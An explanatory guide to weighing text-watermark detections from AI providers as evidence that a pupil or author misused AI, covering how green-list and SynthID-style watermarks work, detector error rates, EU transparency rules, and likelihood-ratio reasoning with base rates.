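# How to weigh text watermark detections as evidence of AI misuse

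## What a text watermark is and what a detector reports

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider uses a secret key to put into its language model's choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a watermark detector, which is software that has the key, can test a passage for it. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic and OpenAI started doing so in 2026, largely because European Union law now requires it. Schools, newsrooms and public authorities can apply to use some of the detectors, but those given access have to interpret the results themselves.

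Suppose a teacher at a school with access to Anthropic's detector submits a pupil's 600-word essay on the causes of the First World War, and the detector reports a watermark from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. This means that the detector score, a number computed from the words of the essay, was above a cut-off. The test doesn't use any record of the pupil using Claude. Some essays written without AI will also score above the cut-off. How many depends on how the watermark pattern gets into a text and where the provider set the cut-off.

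### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words and "sugary" is not. Normally a random number determines whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". In a watermarked model, a calculation from a secret key and the few preceding words determines it instead. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the calculation at every position and check whether the words agree with it more often than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players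 take their rolls from the digits of pi. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can tell afterwards where the rolls came from.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed the green list, which is the easiest scheme to follow by hand. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed fraction g of all tokens. The program raises the probabilities of the green tokens, and the model then samples from the adjusted probabilities. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, and no particular word becomes conspicuously common.

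As an invented example, let g be one half, and let the program multiply the weight of every green token by nine before it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" start at 50% each. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 90%. The two words have different colours half of the time. They are both green a quarter of the time and both red a quarter of the time, and in those cases their probabilities stay at 50%. Over many even choices of this kind, the model writes a green token with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70%, compared with 50% for a person writing without the key.

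The detector needs the text and the key, and it can do without the prompt. It recreates the split at each position and counts. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the count expected in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, which measures how much that count typically varies by chance. A passage of 200 tokens with 120 green ones gets z = (120 − 100) / √50 = 2.83. The p-value is the probability that text with no watermark would score at least this high. Here it is 0.0023, or about one unmarked passage in 430.

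The formula treats the colours in unmarked text as independent draws. A text that repeats one phrase many times violates this assumption, because the same preceding tokens produce the same split every time. A detector that counts each repeat therefore overstates the evidence.

Google and Anthropic use a different scheme. Google DeepMind published it in 2024 as SynthID-Text, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "My favorite tropical fruit is". The model gives mango a probability of 50%, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%. The program draws several candidates from these probabilities, say eight, so mango usually appears more than once. The candidates then compete in a knockout tournament. In the first round, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether each fruit gets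 a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss breaks ties. The four winners go on to a second round and the two remaining candidates to a third, with new 0s and 1s each time. The final winner becomes the next token. Over many keys, each fruit wins about as often as it would have been chosen without the tournament. The green list doesn't preserve these frequencies, because it changes the model's probabilities directly.

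To test a text, the detector works out the 0s and 1s of its tokens and averages them over all positions and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. Omidi and colleagues show that in marked text, the expected value in a given round is (3 − C) / 4, where C is the probability that two candidates drawn at that stage are the same token. For the fruit, C in the first round is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so the expected value is 0.66.

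SynthID-Text also has a Bayesian score between 0 and 1. It compares how probable the observed 0s and 1s are with and without a watermark, then combines this with an assumed share of watermarked texts. The score may not be the probability that a particular student's essay is watermarked, because the assumed share comes from the labelled texts on which the developers fitted the detector, and the share in a teacher's class may be very different.

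### Why length and subject matter so much

In the green-list formula, the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length doubles z. In the table, only the length varies. The share of green tokens is 60% and g is one half.

| Tokens | Words, roughly | Green tokens expected without a mark | Green tokens counted | z | p-value |
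| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 38 | 25 | 30 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 2.83 | 0.0023 |
| 800 | 600 | 400 | 480 | 5.66 | 0.000000008 |

The last row is about the length of the pupil's essay. The same density of green tokens in a single paragraph of that essay would be weak evidence. Every illustrates the method with eight interchangeable words. Seven of them agree with the key in a marked text, and four in an ordinary one. If each word has an even chance of agreeing by luck, seven or more will agree in 9 out of 256 ordinary texts, or 3.5%, which is far too high a false positive rate for an accusation.

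Longer text helps detection only where the model had a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", as Anthropic points out, the only suitable next word is "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9%, and it is red while every alternative is green, the ninefold boost from the example above still leaves it at 99.1%. The tournament has the same problem because nearly all the candidates are "Mathematica", so C is close to 1 and the expected value falls to 0.5, the same as for unmarked text.

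The 60% in the table fits prose in which half the tokens involve an even choice (70% green) and the other half involve none (50% green). In computer code or a mathematical derivation, perhaps one token in ten involves a choice. The green share then drops to 52%, so a marked passage of 200 tokens has 104 green ones and a z of 0.57. More than a quarter of unmarked passages score at least that high. Reaching the prose passage's z of 2.83 would take 5,000 tokens. The mark can be a little easier to detect in code with comments, since comments are ordinary prose. It is about as hard to detect in short factual answers as in code. The same is true of text that Claude only proofread, where only the few corrections can carry the mark.

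A watermark test works fairly well on an essay about the causes of a war but poorly on a page of solved equations.

### Thresholds and the two error rates

Most users of a detector will see a positive or negative result rather than a score. The detector reports a watermark when the score is above a set threshold. This threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector reports as watermarked. In the green-list scheme, a threshold of z = 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of 3.09 gives 0.1%, provided that unwatermarked texts behave like coin tosses.

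Unlike the p-value, which is calculated from a single text's score, the false positive rate depends on the threshold and is the same for every text the detector tests. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate reports "positive" for an essay with a p-value of 0.000000008 and for one with a p-value of 0.009, though the first result is far stronger. A teacher who is told only "positive" cannot tell how strong the result is. Neither the p-value nor the false positive rate is the probability that the pupil wrote the essay unaided, which depends on many things besides the score.

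A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector reports as watermarked. A detection rate means little without the length of the texts, their subject and how much they were edited. For the watermarked prose described above, at 200 tokens and with no editing, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the detection rate from about 70% to about 39%. At 400 tokens the drop is smaller, from about 96% to about 83%.

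Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, a small open model, using 1,500 marked and 10,000 unmarked texts of 400 tokens each. Omidi and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 85% of the marked texts, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. OpenAI's detection rate for its own watermark rises with length, from about 80% at 200 tokens to about 95% at 400 for text on psychology (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

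### How style detectors differ

Many teachers will have come across another kind of AI detector, the style detector. Products such as Pangram and GPTZero guess from the style of a text whether an AI wrote it, without using a watermark key. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" as one of the habits that can reveal a model's writing.

A style detector can flag AI text that carries no watermark. But it may also mistake a pupil's stiff, regular sentences for a machine's, and its developers can only estimate how often this happens by testing it on samples of human writing. Li Chen and Kim object that such tools offer no mathematical guarantee and that their error rates vary with style, topic and length. Information Age reports that OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

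A watermark's key does not depend on how anyone writes, so a person's stiff style should not raise the score. Developers can also calculate the scores to expect from unmarked text before testing any. This makes a low false positive rate easier to justify, though someone still has to check the calculation against real texts. However, Claude's detector tests only for Claude's key, so an essay from another company's model counts as unmarked.

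The teacher therefore can't infer the error rate of one kind of software from a result produced by the other. A school's bad experience with a style detector is no reason to dismiss a watermark result, and a small p-value from a watermark detector doesn't make a style detector's percentage more credible.

### The European rules, and who can test what

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to DLA Piper (2026), the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after the European Commission issued guidelines on it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a company column.

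The practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and around 190 organisations have signed (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). An image file can carry both signed metadata and a watermark, and signatories are generally expected to use both. Free-form text has nowhere to put metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories may leave very short text unmarked but must mark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 words), although, according to the Code, the mark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

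Because of that weakness, signatories may limit the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, who must get free access. Under the Code, these experts include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and educational organisations. The restriction is supposed to last only until more reliable methods are available.

Anthropic marks text more widely than the other two large providers. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, and the mark is also present when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the watermark, up to the current Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Some listed models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not carry it reliably when someone has changed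 the temperature, top_p or top_k, the settings that control how freely the model picks among likely tokens. Text that an older model wrote before Anthropic added marking to that model has no watermark.

According to The Next Web (2026), the Act does not require marking for standard editing such as grammar correction, but Claude's watermark is applied at the model level whatever the task. So a pupil who asked Claude only to tidy up an essay may have handed in some watermarked words, though often too few to detect.

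Anthropic's detector is in private preview. The kinds of organisation named in the Code, including schools, can apply for access, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. There was no sign that access widened during the autumn, and on 20 November Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for the mark. Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

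OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI's system, textGrain, puts a statistical signal into word choices. In October 2026 the company began introducing it for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but only in the EU. Business customers anywhere who use OpenAI's models through its API can turn on the watermark, which is off by default, for selected models. Rijo observes that OpenAI's documents do not define which ChatGPT or Codex output is eligible. The rollout was still under way in early November, and TIMEWELL could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

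*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that approved researchers and expert organisations can apply for OpenAI's detector case by case. The detector reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark, but does not reveal the user or the conversation. OpenAI's public verification page handles images and audio, not text. A ChatGPT essay by a pupil in California will normally have no watermark. California's AI Transparency Act does not change this, because it covers images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA.

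Information Age reports that Google marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, but Google's terms for outside testing of Gemini text are harder to determine than its rivals'. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* presented an open-source version of SynthID-Text in 2024 that lets developers mark and detect the output of their own models with their own keys. It can't detect the watermark in an essay from Gemini without Google's key.

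A teacher who suspects AI use but doesn't know which model was involved must currently check each provider's detector separately. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can agree on a common way to route queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable marker to the content that identifies the right detector, run a shared detector, or use another arrangement that works comparably well.

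Users can already ask a signatory for a digitally signed copy of a result. The copy must contain at least a time stamp, an identifier of the detection service and a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact text tested). If the pupil appeals, the school can then prove which version of the essay it tested and when. The copy doesn't have to include the score or the threshold, so a school that wants them will have to ask.

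A school will also have to ask about the detector's error rate. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to show low error rates on varied samples, but it sets no maximum, and providers may rely on internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A school that tests 2,000 unmarked essays a year would expect 20 false positives if the false positive rate is 1%, and one every five years if it is 0.01%.

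## What is being alleged: a mark, a model, a person or misuse

Suppose the teacher with the positive result writes to the head of department: "The detector shows that this essay is AI." The sentence could mean any of four things:

- The text carries the watermark.
- A marked model (one whose output carries a text watermark on the product and settings in question) produced or processed the words.
- The pupil used that model.
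- The pupil's use of the model broke a rule.

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. If a parent ran the essay through Claude without telling the pupil, a watermarking model processed the words, but the pupil never used it. Or the pupil may have used Claude in a way the course allows. The detector tests only whether the text carries the watermark, so the rest of the allegation needs other evidence.

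### The hierarchy of propositions

Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with glass and blood. In 1998 Roger Cook, Ian Evett and colleagues sorted the claims that scientific evidence can bear on into three levels called source, activity and offence. The University of Dundee's *4.7 Hierarchy of propositions*, part of an online textbook, gives examples. The claim that glass on the defendant's clothing came from a smashed window is about source, the claim that the defendant kicked someone is about activity, and the claim that the kick was an assault is about an offence. Each claim is paired with a competing one, such as that the glass came from somewhere else. The textbook also has a lower level, sub-source, for claims such as that the DNA on a garment came from the defendant, whatever kind of cell it was in.

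Evidence that is strong at one level may be weak at the next. If a glass fragment's measurements match the broken window, it probably came from that window, but a bystander could have picked up fragments too. Science is well equipped to answer questions of source, according to the University of Dundee's *4.10 Source level propositions*, but questions of activity often matter more because they are closer to the offence. Even if it is proven that someone kicked the window, the kick may have been lawful in the circumstances.

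The four claims about the essay fit these levels fairly well:

| Claim | Level | A competing claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text carries the watermark | Sub-source | The text is unmarked and scored high by chance | The detector's error rate and the date of the text |
| A marked model produced or processed the words | Source | Someone forged the pattern without using the model | Grounds for ruling out forgery |
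| The pupil used the model | Activity | Someone else used it, or the pupil copied marked text from a website | Drafts, version history, account records, the pupil's explanation |
| The use broke a rule | Offence | The rule allowed this use | The wording of the rule, any permission, what the pupil asked the model to do |

The date of a text can rule out a watermark. Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). If the pupil had handed in the same essay in May, a positive result would be a false positive, however small the p-value.

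The detector does not help identify the user. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information that could identify the user, the organisation or the chat. The teacher therefore needs other evidence connecting this pupil to the model, such as a saved conversation in the pupil's account or an admission. A version history showing 600 words pasted at once would help, though the pupil might have pasted them from their own notes.

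"The pupil used Claude" is also too vague for most purposes. The teacher should state what the pupil allegedly did with it, such as "The pupil had Claude compose the argument", and compare that with a specific alternative, such as "The pupil wrote the essay in Polish and had Claude translate it". Otherwise the teacher may mistake evidence of harmless use for evidence of cheating.

Even when a detection is correct, the use may have broken no rule. The Next Web explains that the EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a named, accountable editor has reviewed it. Novels and marketing copy need no label. A platform that finds Claude's watermark in an unlabelled news article would therefore have to check whether such an editor reviewed the article before concluding that the publisher breached the Act.

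A school can't repeat the test for Anthropic's watermark without the company's key, so it depends on Anthropic for that part of the evidence. The investor Bill Gurley went further, objecting that if only Anthropic can read the mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor", The Next Web reports. That goes too far, because the school can still decide whether its own rules were broken. Criminal cases similarly leave the question of the offence to the fact finder (the judge or jury), as the University of Dundee's *4.8 Offense level propositions* explains.

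### What providers say a mark means

In its August post, Anthropic says that its watermark can only show that Claude was likely involved with the content at some point, which is a claim about the model, not the user. The mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. On its help page, Anthropic says that the content "may have been processed by Claude". It explains that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, and that the output can carry a mark even if the ideas, text or data came from elsewhere. Someone may also have excerpted the marked text afterwards or combined it with other material.

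Some of these uses leave a stronger mark than others. A translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading, which the help page lists alongside translation, leaves it at most in the few corrections, because Claude outputs the whole essay again but has almost no choice about the words it copies.

The green-list example gives an idea of the difference. For an essay of 800 tokens, with the same green shares as before (60% for Claude's tokens, 50% for the pupil's) and the 0.1% threshold of z = 3.09, the results are:

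| What Claude did | Tokens Claude chose | Expected z | Chance of a positive result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote or translated the essay | 800 | 5.66 | Over 99% |
| Polished most sentences | 600 | 4.24 | About 88% |
| Corrected grammar and punctuation | 40 | 0.28 | About 0.25% |

On these figures, a positive result is about 400 times as likely if Claude wrote the essay as if it only corrected the grammar. The teacher would have good reason to doubt a pupil who says that Claude just fixed the commas. But the result is only slightly more likely if Claude wrote the essay than if it polished the pupil's draft, and no more likely than if it translated one, so it gives the teacher almost no reason to doubt a pupil who says Claude did either of those.

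OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own watermark. According to Abu-Fadel, the company says a watermark doesn't determine who owns a text or prove that a person did or did not contribute to it.

### Whether a perfect detector would measure contribution

Many people who test a text want to know how much of the thinking was the author's own. Earp (2026) argues in *Watermarks are not the solution* that even a technically perfect detector might be a poor guide to this. The argument, developed with Julian Savulescu, Udo Schüklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, is mainly about academic publishing, where editors care about things like originality, credit and responsibility. A watermark is a property of the wording and doesn't identify where the ideas, arguments or evidence came from.

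One hypothetical historian spends three years in the archives, reaches a new conclusion about the outbreak of a war and has Claude write the article from detailed notes. Another asks Claude for an original thesis and supporting arguments, then writes the article without further help. A perfect detector would find a watermark only in the first article, although the first historian contributed far more than the second.

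The example shows that a person can contribute substantially to a text that carries a watermark, but not how often this happens. That depends on how people in a given setting use the models. A positive result will be a fairly good sign that a pupil contributed little if nearly every pupil in the class who uses Claude has it write the whole essay, but a poor one if most pupils in the class write in a second language and use Claude to translate. Earp and colleagues' claim that watermarks may correlate poorly with a lack of contribution is plausible for academic publishing, but a school would have to find out how its own pupils use AI.

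*Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (BMJ, 2026), a reply to earlier work by Earp and colleagues, argues that journals should set aside the question of who or what wrote a manuscript, because their purpose is to certify that it makes a competent and original contribution, and reviewers can judge that from the manuscript itself. This may work for journals, which want good articles. But a school sets an essay to find out what the pupil can do, and a teacher can't learn that from an essay written by Claude, however good it is.

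A simpler reply to Earp and colleagues is that some rules forbid any use of AI. A pupil who takes notes into a closed-book exam has broken the rule even if every idea in the answer is their own. If a course bans AI in the same way, the pupil's contribution is no defence. Earp and colleagues allow for this, accepting that even imperfect evidence of a model's involvement may help investigators look into undisclosed use or breaches of institutional rules. The reply succeeds for such rules if the school can also show who used the model.

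How much Claude contributed still matters for the penalty. A pupil who had Claude translate their own argument has done something less serious than one who had Claude supply the argument. It also matters when a school considers whom a ban will catch. A watermark test will usually miss a pupil who takes an argument from Claude and writes it up in their own words, but it will usually flag one who has Claude translate their own essay. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, warns that watermarks may reveal only that the writer needed help with English.

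Style detectors have burdened the same group differently. Earp cites research by Liang and colleagues, who found that seven detectors often misclassified essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated but classified almost all the comparison essays by native speakers correctly. A watermark detector should avoid that error, and a positive result on a translated essay is correct. But a school that bans all AI use may still accuse more of its non-native speakers, and it should decide before testing whether it is willing to do that.

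### One result, four essays and three rules

Suppose four pupils each hand in a 600-word essay, and Anthropic's detector correctly reports a watermark in all four. Each pupil used Claude personally.

- Anna gave Claude the question and handed in its answer. She declared nothing.
- Piotr wrote his essay in Polish and had Claude translate it. He said so on the cover sheet.
- Grace wrote her essay in English and had Claude rewrite most of the sentences for style. She declared nothing.
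- Sam had Claude draft the essay from his dictated notes. The school had given him written permission because of a disability, and the permission overrides the course rules.

The course might have one of three rules, which are also invented. The first bans all AI use. The second lets pupils use AI to translate or improve their wording, but not to supply content. The third allows any use that the pupil declares.

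| Pupil | No AI | Language help only | Any declared use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna (ghostwritten) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Piotr (translated) | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Grace (polished) | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Sam (drafted with permission) | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The result is most useful under the ban. Once the teacher has established that a pupil used Claude, the pupil has broken the rule unless they have an exemption such as Sam's. The teacher doesn't need to know whether Claude wrote or translated the essay to decide that, but does need to know it to set a fair penalty.

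If the course allows language help, only Anna has broken the rule, but the detector can't distinguish her essay from Piotr's. Claude chose the words in both essays, so each is equally likely to test positive. The teacher would learn more from Piotr's Polish draft, from either pupil's conversation with Claude, or from ten minutes of questions about the essay's argument.

Where pupils may use AI if they declare it, the teacher can compare each result with the cover sheet. Anna and Grace have positive results and no declaration, which supports an allegation of undeclared use against both. Piotr's declaration accounts for his result, but the detector can't confirm that a declaration is true. If Anna had written "translated from Polish" on her cover sheet, that would have accounted for her result just as well, and the teacher would have had to ask for the Polish draft.

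## From detector score to weight of evidence

The teacher can calculate how strongly a detector score supports the first of the four claims, that the text carries the watermark. But a small p-value is easy to misinterpret.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose the teacher tests a 150-word paragraph of the essay with a green-list detector and finds 120 green tokens out of 200. The p-value is 0.0023. The teacher concludes that the paragraph has a 0.23% chance of being unmarked, and so a 99.77% chance of being marked.

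Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy. The p-value is the probability of such a high score if the paragraph is unmarked, but the teacher wants the probability that the paragraph is unmarked, given such a high score. The two can be very different. If the paragraph was written before the provider switched its watermark on, the p-value is still 0.0023, but the probability that the paragraph is unmarked is 100%.

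The best-known victim of the fallacy is Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. At her murder trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. He had squared the figure for a single cot death, about one in 8,500, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. They may well not be, because brothers share genes and a home. But even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Mothers also very rarely murder two babies, and the jury needed to compare the two explanations. The jury convicted Clark, but the Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised the use of the figure in 2001, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results that suggested a natural cause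 for the second death.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The comparison missing from Clark's trial is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the alternative is true

A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. A ratio of 1 supports neither.

For the teacher's paragraph, the claim is that it carries the watermark and the alternative is that it doesn't. In unmarked text, half the tokens are green on average. In marked prose of the kind described earlier, 60% are. Each green token is therefore 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the claim, and each red one 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If the tokens are independent, these factors multiply:

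1.2^120 × 0.8^80 ≈ 56

The result is about 56 times as probable if the paragraph is marked. This figure depends on what marked text of that kind looks like, whereas the p-value describes only unmarked text. The same 120 green tokens, with the same p-value of 0.0023, can have very different ratios:

| Kind of text | Green share if marked | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, with a choice at one token in ten | 52% | 4 |
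| Prose, with a choice at every second token | 60% | 56 |
| Text with an even choice at every token | 70% | 0.6 |

In the last row, the evidence very slightly favours no watermark, even though 120 green tokens is surprisingly many for an unmarked text. It is also surprisingly few for a marked passage of that kind, which would have about 140, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

To get from the ratio to a probability, the teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of comparable texts that carry the mark. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

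posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If one in five comparable paragraphs carries the mark, the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The posterior odds are 56 × 0.25 = 14, so the posterior probability is 14/15, or 93%. If only one in 200 does, the same calculation gives 22%.

### How forensic scientists report a ratio

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) built its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) on four principles:

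- Balance: the expert considers the findings under at least two competing propositions.
- Logic: the expert gives the probability of the findings if each proposition is true, and does not give the probability that a proposition is true.
- Robustness: the expert can defend the figures under questioning, with data or relevant experience.
- Transparency: a reader can follow how the expert reached the conclusion, and from what information.

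A report that follows the guideline might state, "This result is about 80 times more probable if the essay carries OpenAI's watermark than if it does not." Shortening this to "The essay is about 80 times more likely to carry the watermark than not" would be wrong, because that is true only if half of all comparable essays carry the watermark.

The guideline includes an example scale for putting ratios into words. Ratios from 2 to 10 give weak support, those up to 100 moderate support, those up to 1,000 moderately strong support, and those up to 10,000 strong support. On that scale, a ratio of 80 gives moderate support.

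### OpenAI's published figures

When a detector reports only "positive" or "negative", the likelihood ratio for a positive is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. OpenAI's tests of October 2026 provide both rates for its textGrain watermark under some conditions. Rijo gives the rates by text length. 樊 (2026) also gives the rates after editing, in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on OpenAI's technical report and an interview with its first author, Xiang Li. All the rates are for a target false positive rate of 1%.

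| Text tested | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% | 80 |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% | 95 |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, before editing | 92% | 92 |
| The same, 10% replaced with synonyms | 66% | 66 |
| The same, 25% replaced with synonyms | 17% | 17 |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower", no figure | Unknown |
| Translated text | No figure | Unknown |

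The editing test starts from 92% rather than 95%, probably because it used different texts. The edits were synonym substitutions, so a teacher can't infer from the 17% what happens when a pupil rewrites a quarter of the essay in one block. On translation, 樊 reports only that it can cause the detector to miss a watermark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI watermark held up well against paraphrasing but poorly against translation and rewriting by another model. Translation may well defeat textGrain too, but these tests don't measure how often.

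A few synonyms can weaken detection this much partly because textGrain deliberately limits how much the key can influence each word. In Li's example, "warm" and "cold" are equally likely in a sentence about the weather. With half of the keys the model writes "warm" 70% of the time, and with the other half 30%, so one word carries little evidence. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how the proposed detector adds up this evidence. For each token, the detector uses the key to calculate a number Y between 0 and 1. In unmarked text every value of Y is equally likely, while in marked text high values are more common. The score is the sum of −log(1 − Y) over all tokens.

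In unmarked text each term averages 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, a 200-token passage must average about 1.17 to count as positive, and a 400-token passage about 1.12. A synonym chosen by the pupil contributes 1 on average, like any unmarked word. It can also remove the signal from the next few words, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to calculate Y. If the scores are roughly normal, the drop in the detection rate from 92% to 66% means that replacing 10% of the words removed about a quarter of the signal. Replacing 25% lowered the rate to 17%, which means it removed more than 60% of the signal.

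A positive result on a heavily edited text is still evidence. The detector catches only 17% of heavily edited watermarked texts, but at a false positive rate of 1%, a positive is 17 times as probable for one of these as for an unmarked text. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the ratio only to 100. The false positive rate matters far more, because the 1% is only a target. If the true rate on school essays were 2%, every ratio in the table would halve.

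Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) shows how much a stricter threshold can help. The French AI company reports that its new watermark and detector found 91% to 95% of marked 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of over 900. The system beat comparable versions of textGrain and SynthID-Text in Mistral's tests. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID, but Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures. A school should be cautious about both rankings because each company was testing its own product.

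### What the base rate does to the result

Suppose several schools in the EU use OpenAI's detector to test 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, one from each pupil's essay, and that the rates for psychology apply. The ratio is 80 whatever the base rate, but the number of false accusations per correct one is not:

| Base rate | Marked passages | Correct positives | False positives | Posterior probability |
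| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 95% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | About 100 | 29% |

In the last row, about seven in ten positives are wrong, even though the detector is working as designed. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. That rate might be good enough to start an inquiry when the base rate is 20%, but at 2% or less it leaves far too much doubt for a positive result to decide a case. With a likelihood ratio of 900, the posterior probability at a base rate of 2% would be 95% instead of 62%.

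#### Estimating the base rate

The base rate must be for the same claim as the ratio, which here is that a passage carries OpenAI's watermark. A survey in which 60% of pupils admit to using AI doesn't give a base rate of 60%, because some will have asked only for ideas and others will have used a product that doesn't watermark its text. If 30% of pupils have a model write or rewrite most of the essay, and 40% of those use an OpenAI product that does watermark its text, the base rate is 12% and a positive result gives a posterior probability of 92%.

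In California, the base rate of watermarked text could be close to zero even with the same survey results, because ChatGPT's text is normally unmarked there. A few pupils might use an app whose developer has switched on OpenAI's watermark. If one passage in 1,000 is watermarked this way, a passage that tests positive has only a 7% probability of carrying the watermark, even in a class where everybody uses ChatGPT.

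A school can also estimate the base rate from its own test results. If b is the base rate, the expected share of positives is 0.80b + 0.01(1 − b). Suppose 35 of 500 passages test positive, which is 7%. Then

b = (0.07 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 7.6%

and about 87% of the positives are correct. With only 500 passages, chance alone could move the estimate to anywhere between roughly 5% and 10%. It is also only as good as the error rates. If the false positive rate were really 3%, the base rate would be 5.2% and only 59% of the positives would be correct.

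Estimates of the base rate go out of date quickly. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, sampled 160 posts a year from the discussion forum LessWrong and ran them through Pangram, the style detector. Pangram flagged 16% of new users' posts in 2024 and 74% in 2026. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. The share flagged can differ from the true base rate, but Pangram flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020, so most of the increase is probably real.

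#### Who should supply it, and whether it is fair

Under the ENFSI guideline, the expert reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the posterior probability to whoever decides the case. Similarly, a detector's provider can measure how the detector behaves on marked and unmarked text, but it doesn't know how common AI misuse is in a particular class. The school should therefore supply that base rate, preferably as a range, and write it down before anyone sees the results. A teacher who tests only the essays that look suspicious can start from a higher base rate, but shouldn't count the suspicion again as separate evidence.

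An accused pupil may object that what other pupils do is no evidence against them. Ruby's figures show why this objection is serious. If they were the base rates for a watermark, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 80 would give a posterior probability of 99.6% for a new user and 84% for an established one. A new user who wrote every word would be under more suspicion than an established user with the same result, because of what other new users had posted.

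However, where misuse is uncommon, the base rate is often the accused pupil's best defence, so leaving it out does not protect them. Anyone who reads a ratio of 80 as odds of 80 to 1 has unknowingly assumed that half of all pupils handed in marked text, which is much harsher than assuming 2% did.

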